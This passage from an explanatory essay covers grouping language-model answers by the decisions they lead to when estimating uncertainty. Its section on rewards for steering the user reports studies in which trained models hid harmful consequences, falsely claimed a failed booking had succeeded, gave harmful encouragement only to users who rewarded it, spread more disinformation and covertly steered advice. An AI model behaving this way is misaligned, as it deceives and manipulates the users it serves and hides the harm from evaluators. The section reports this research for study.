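A gardener who chooses in the morning where to put the plants shows why. Moving them next to the house wall causes a loss of 2, and leaving them in the open causes none. Frost comes in the evening, and covering the plants is best in both places. By the wall, covering them limits the further loss to 5. In the open, the cover protects them less well and the loss is 25. Merging the two evening states because both lead to "cover" gives them a single value, here the average loss of 15:

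| Morning choice | True total loss | Total loss after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Move the plants to the wall | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 15 = 17 |
| Leave them in the open | 25 | 15 |

The gardener would choose correctly in the evening but wrongly in the morning, because the merged state hides the advantage of the wall. A rule that also compared the value of covering the plants would have kept the two states separate.

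What merged states have in common also affects learning from experience. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it. Walsh and colleagues report that it still finds an optimal policy if merged states share the values of all their actions. If they share only the best action and its value, the estimates may never settle unless the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns, but the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. If they share only the best action, Q-learning can settle on a suboptimal policy.

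In a small test world, each state has two position coordinates, a colour and a counter. One coordinate is enough to determine the best action, but planning with that coordinate alone gives a suboptimal policy. Under the safer rules, preserving the value of the best action requires both coordinates, and preserving the values of all actions also requires the colour.

These theorems concern states of an environment, not sampled answers, but they apply when a system stores an answer and plans with it later. An assistant that stored only "cover" for each night could repeat tonight's advice, but would lack the information to decide whether moving the plants was worthwhile. Grouping by best action loses nothing for a single decision that no earlier choice depends on.

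### Measured grouping errors

Even when the decision problem is right, a procedure can put answers in the wrong groups. The available error rates concern meaning.

Chejarla used a small entailment model to group short answers to trivia and search questions, then labelled a random sample of 200 of the 9,812 merged pairs. He was the only labeller, and judged 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 (8%) clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong merges joined different proper nouns, such as "bagpuss" and "casper". Given sampling error alone, the true rate of clearly wrong merges could be roughly 5% to 13%. He didn't count pairs that the model had wrongly separated. On these two sets of questions, grouping by entailment lowered the AUROC for detecting wrong answers by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points compared with matching the normalised text. Chejarla didn't test how much of this drop came from wrong merges, and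 expects a larger model to avoid most of them.

McCabe and colleagues compared automatic groupings with those of a human annotator. They used 131 questions with several possible correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often the procedures agreed with the annotator about whether two responses belonged together:

| Grouping procedure | Questions where responses had several meanings | Questions where all responses had one meaning |
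|---|---|---|
| Entailment, judged by a large language model | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Entailment, judged by a smaller model | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Distance between numerical encodings, five versions | 0.66–0.82 | 0.60–0.80 |

A procedure scoring 0.85 would misjudge about seven of the 45 pairs among ten answers. Every error in the last column is a wrong split, because the annotator put all the responses in one group.

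Entropy rises when equivalent answers are wrongly split and falls when different answers are wrongly merged. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites about 94% accuracy for grouping short factual answers with a language model. The main error was splitting long-winded refusals into separate groups, which would make a model that consistently declined to answer seem uncertain.

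One mistake can also cause others if a procedure infers matches from earlier ones instead of checking every pair. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) calculates the average number of misjudged pairs caused by one false match between two groups. The average is 1 if each group has one member, 1.6 if each has two and 2.1 if each has three. Simulations suggest that it grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the group size, reaching about 23 pairs for groups of 128. Some of these errors are wrong splits, because the false match can make the procedure reject correct matches later.

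No published audit appears to give a comparable error rate for grouping free-text answers by decision. *Calibrated?*, whose groups of medical answers come close to decision groups, leaves a larger expert evaluation to future work. The physicians' check of Lee and colleagues' grader isn't comparable because that grader compared each answer with a reference instead of sorting answers into groups.

Some errors that look small when checking for shared meaning could matter a great deal for a decision. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), an automatic procedure sorted 150 labels for public comments into 52 groups. One group, about food access, contained both "healthy food access", from supporters of a proposal, and "reduced food access", from opponents. The researchers split it by hand. The original group might have suited someone listing the topics people raised, but not an official counting support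 for the proposal.

Anyone auditing decision groups would have to ask the intended users what they would do after each answer. They would also have to record how much loss each error would cause, since two procedures with the same error rate could cause very different losses.

### Rewards for steering the user

If a reward is based on users' predicted actions, a model can also increase it by influencing the user instead of giving a better answer. Suppose training rewards forecasts for leading a simulated gardener to the same action. The model could add "cover your plants tonight, to be safe" to every forecast. If the gardener follows this advice, all eight forecasts lead to the same action and get the full reward, even though their temperatures differ as much as before.

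*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence that training can produce such behaviour. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Simulated users who did it had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation. The model learned to leave out the harmful consequences, which greatly increased how often users went ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this rating setup was unrealistic.

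In another setting, a travel-booking tool failed, and users tended to react badly when the model told them. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to discourage the user from travelling. A third experiment simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from background information and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with the rest. A test that averaged over users could easily miss the harmful behaviour.

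The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, although Williams and colleagues found that it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Later work trained models directly on the audience's choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two messages at a time, and the training favoured the one most of them chose. A separate model then checked the messages for deception and other harmful content.

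The clearest case was Qwen3-8B's social media posts. After one type of training, the model won 57.5% of comparisons with the original, and the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. But the same training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's disinformation rate from 7.8% to 5.5%, even though its posts also became slightly more popular. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, usually slightly. For example, misleading claims in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%.

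El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). Training on simulated choices can therefore affect real ones. The human test measured preference, so it doesn't show whether the misleading claims made the pitches more appealing.

Neither experiment used decision groups as a reward, so the evidence is indirect. But both rewarded models for how simulated people responded, and a reward based on predicted actions would do the same.

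Models may also influence decisions without this kind of training. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models covertly steer advice towards their own opinions. The researchers tried to counteract this by altering the models' internal activations, using a direction linked to whether the user and the model agreed. This changed the advice, and control alterations didn't. However, strong alterations made the text less fluent. A decision rule estimated from what people do after receiving such advice will include the effect of the model's opinions.

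Dividing answers into finer groups wouldn't remove the incentive to persuade, since a persuasive sentence could still move the user from one action to another. Rewarding a match with the actual temperature that night would remove that incentive for the forecast itself, because persuasion doesn't change the weather. But this requires waiting for the true temperature, and many questions have no such measurement.

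### Remedies and their costs

Reporting semantic entropy alongside decision entropy shows how much disagreement is lost by grouping answers by decision. For the eight forecasts, a gardener who saw 1.91 bits by meaning and zero by the road service's decision could tell that the apparent agreement depends on whose decision the system used. Reporting both wouldn't reveal the wrong threshold, because the real and assumed rules both give 1.91 bits by meaning and 0.95 by decision. Calculating semantic entropy also requires the pairwise comparisons that grouping by decision avoids.

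The user would then have to know what to do when the two measures disagree. Existing uncertainty measures already disagree a lot. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared the questions that three measures ranked as most uncertain for one model. Its figures imply that, of the tenth of questions that semantic entropy ranked as most uncertain, about 24% were also in the top tenth for a measure based on graded similarity. About 15% were in the top tenth for the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

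Keeping the answers within each decision group lets users correct the groups later. A report such as "cover: five of eight forecasts, from −4 °C to −1 °C" also lets the gardener see that some forecasts are close enough to zero to justify a midnight check. The system has to store the original answers because it may not be able to produce them again. When Chejarla repeated the same requests with random sampling switched off, the main answer changed on 7.7% of questions.

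Storing a few short answers takes little space, but reviewing them can take a lot of work. If someone corrects the grouping rule and applies it to old records, some past actions may rest on answers that no longer match under the corrected rule. Chejarla recommends that people review those cases and that each record include the version of the rule the system used.

A shared partition for several decision problems protects against choosing the wrong problem, as long as the right one is among them. For the eight forecasts, combining the gardener's and the road service's groups gives 0.95 bits and separates every pair that either needs to distinguish. The combined partition still groups −2 °C and −1 °C together, so it fails once the midnight check is available. Each added problem requires another judgement about every answer, and the groups may become almost as fine as the meaning groups.

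Walsh and colleagues use a similar rule for state abstraction, keeping a variable if it matters in any of several example problems. Their guarantees require many examples, and they warn that a small or unrepresentative set may omit a variable that matters in a new problem. Even a large set doesn't guarantee an optimal plan if each example preserves only the best action. Adding decision problems is therefore not enough to correct a horizon that is too short.

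Using finer groups where mistakes cause larger losses prevents more of these errors. Suppose the system groups the eight forecasts by the expected loss from leaving the plants uncovered, in bands of 10. The losses are 39.2 for −4 °C, 36 for −2 °C, 28 for −1 °C and 4 for 2 °C, so −4 °C and −2 °C share a group while −1 °C and 2 °C each have their own. The entropy is 1.56 bits, which is between the values for grouping by decision and grouping by meaning. These groups keep −2 °C and −1 °C apart, so they would still work if the gardener later added the midnight check. Comparing losses would also have separated the plants by the wall from those in the open, since covering them led to losses of 5 and 25.

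*Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) studies a related compromise, merging states whose action values may differ slightly. It bounds the reward the agent can lose as a result, and the bound is zero when the values match exactly.

Grouping answers by their downstream decisions requires estimating the loss from each action under every answer, and the system may lack the information to do this. Errors in those estimates could make it separate answers whose differences don't matter to the decision. Having more groups also makes entropy harder to estimate from a small sample.
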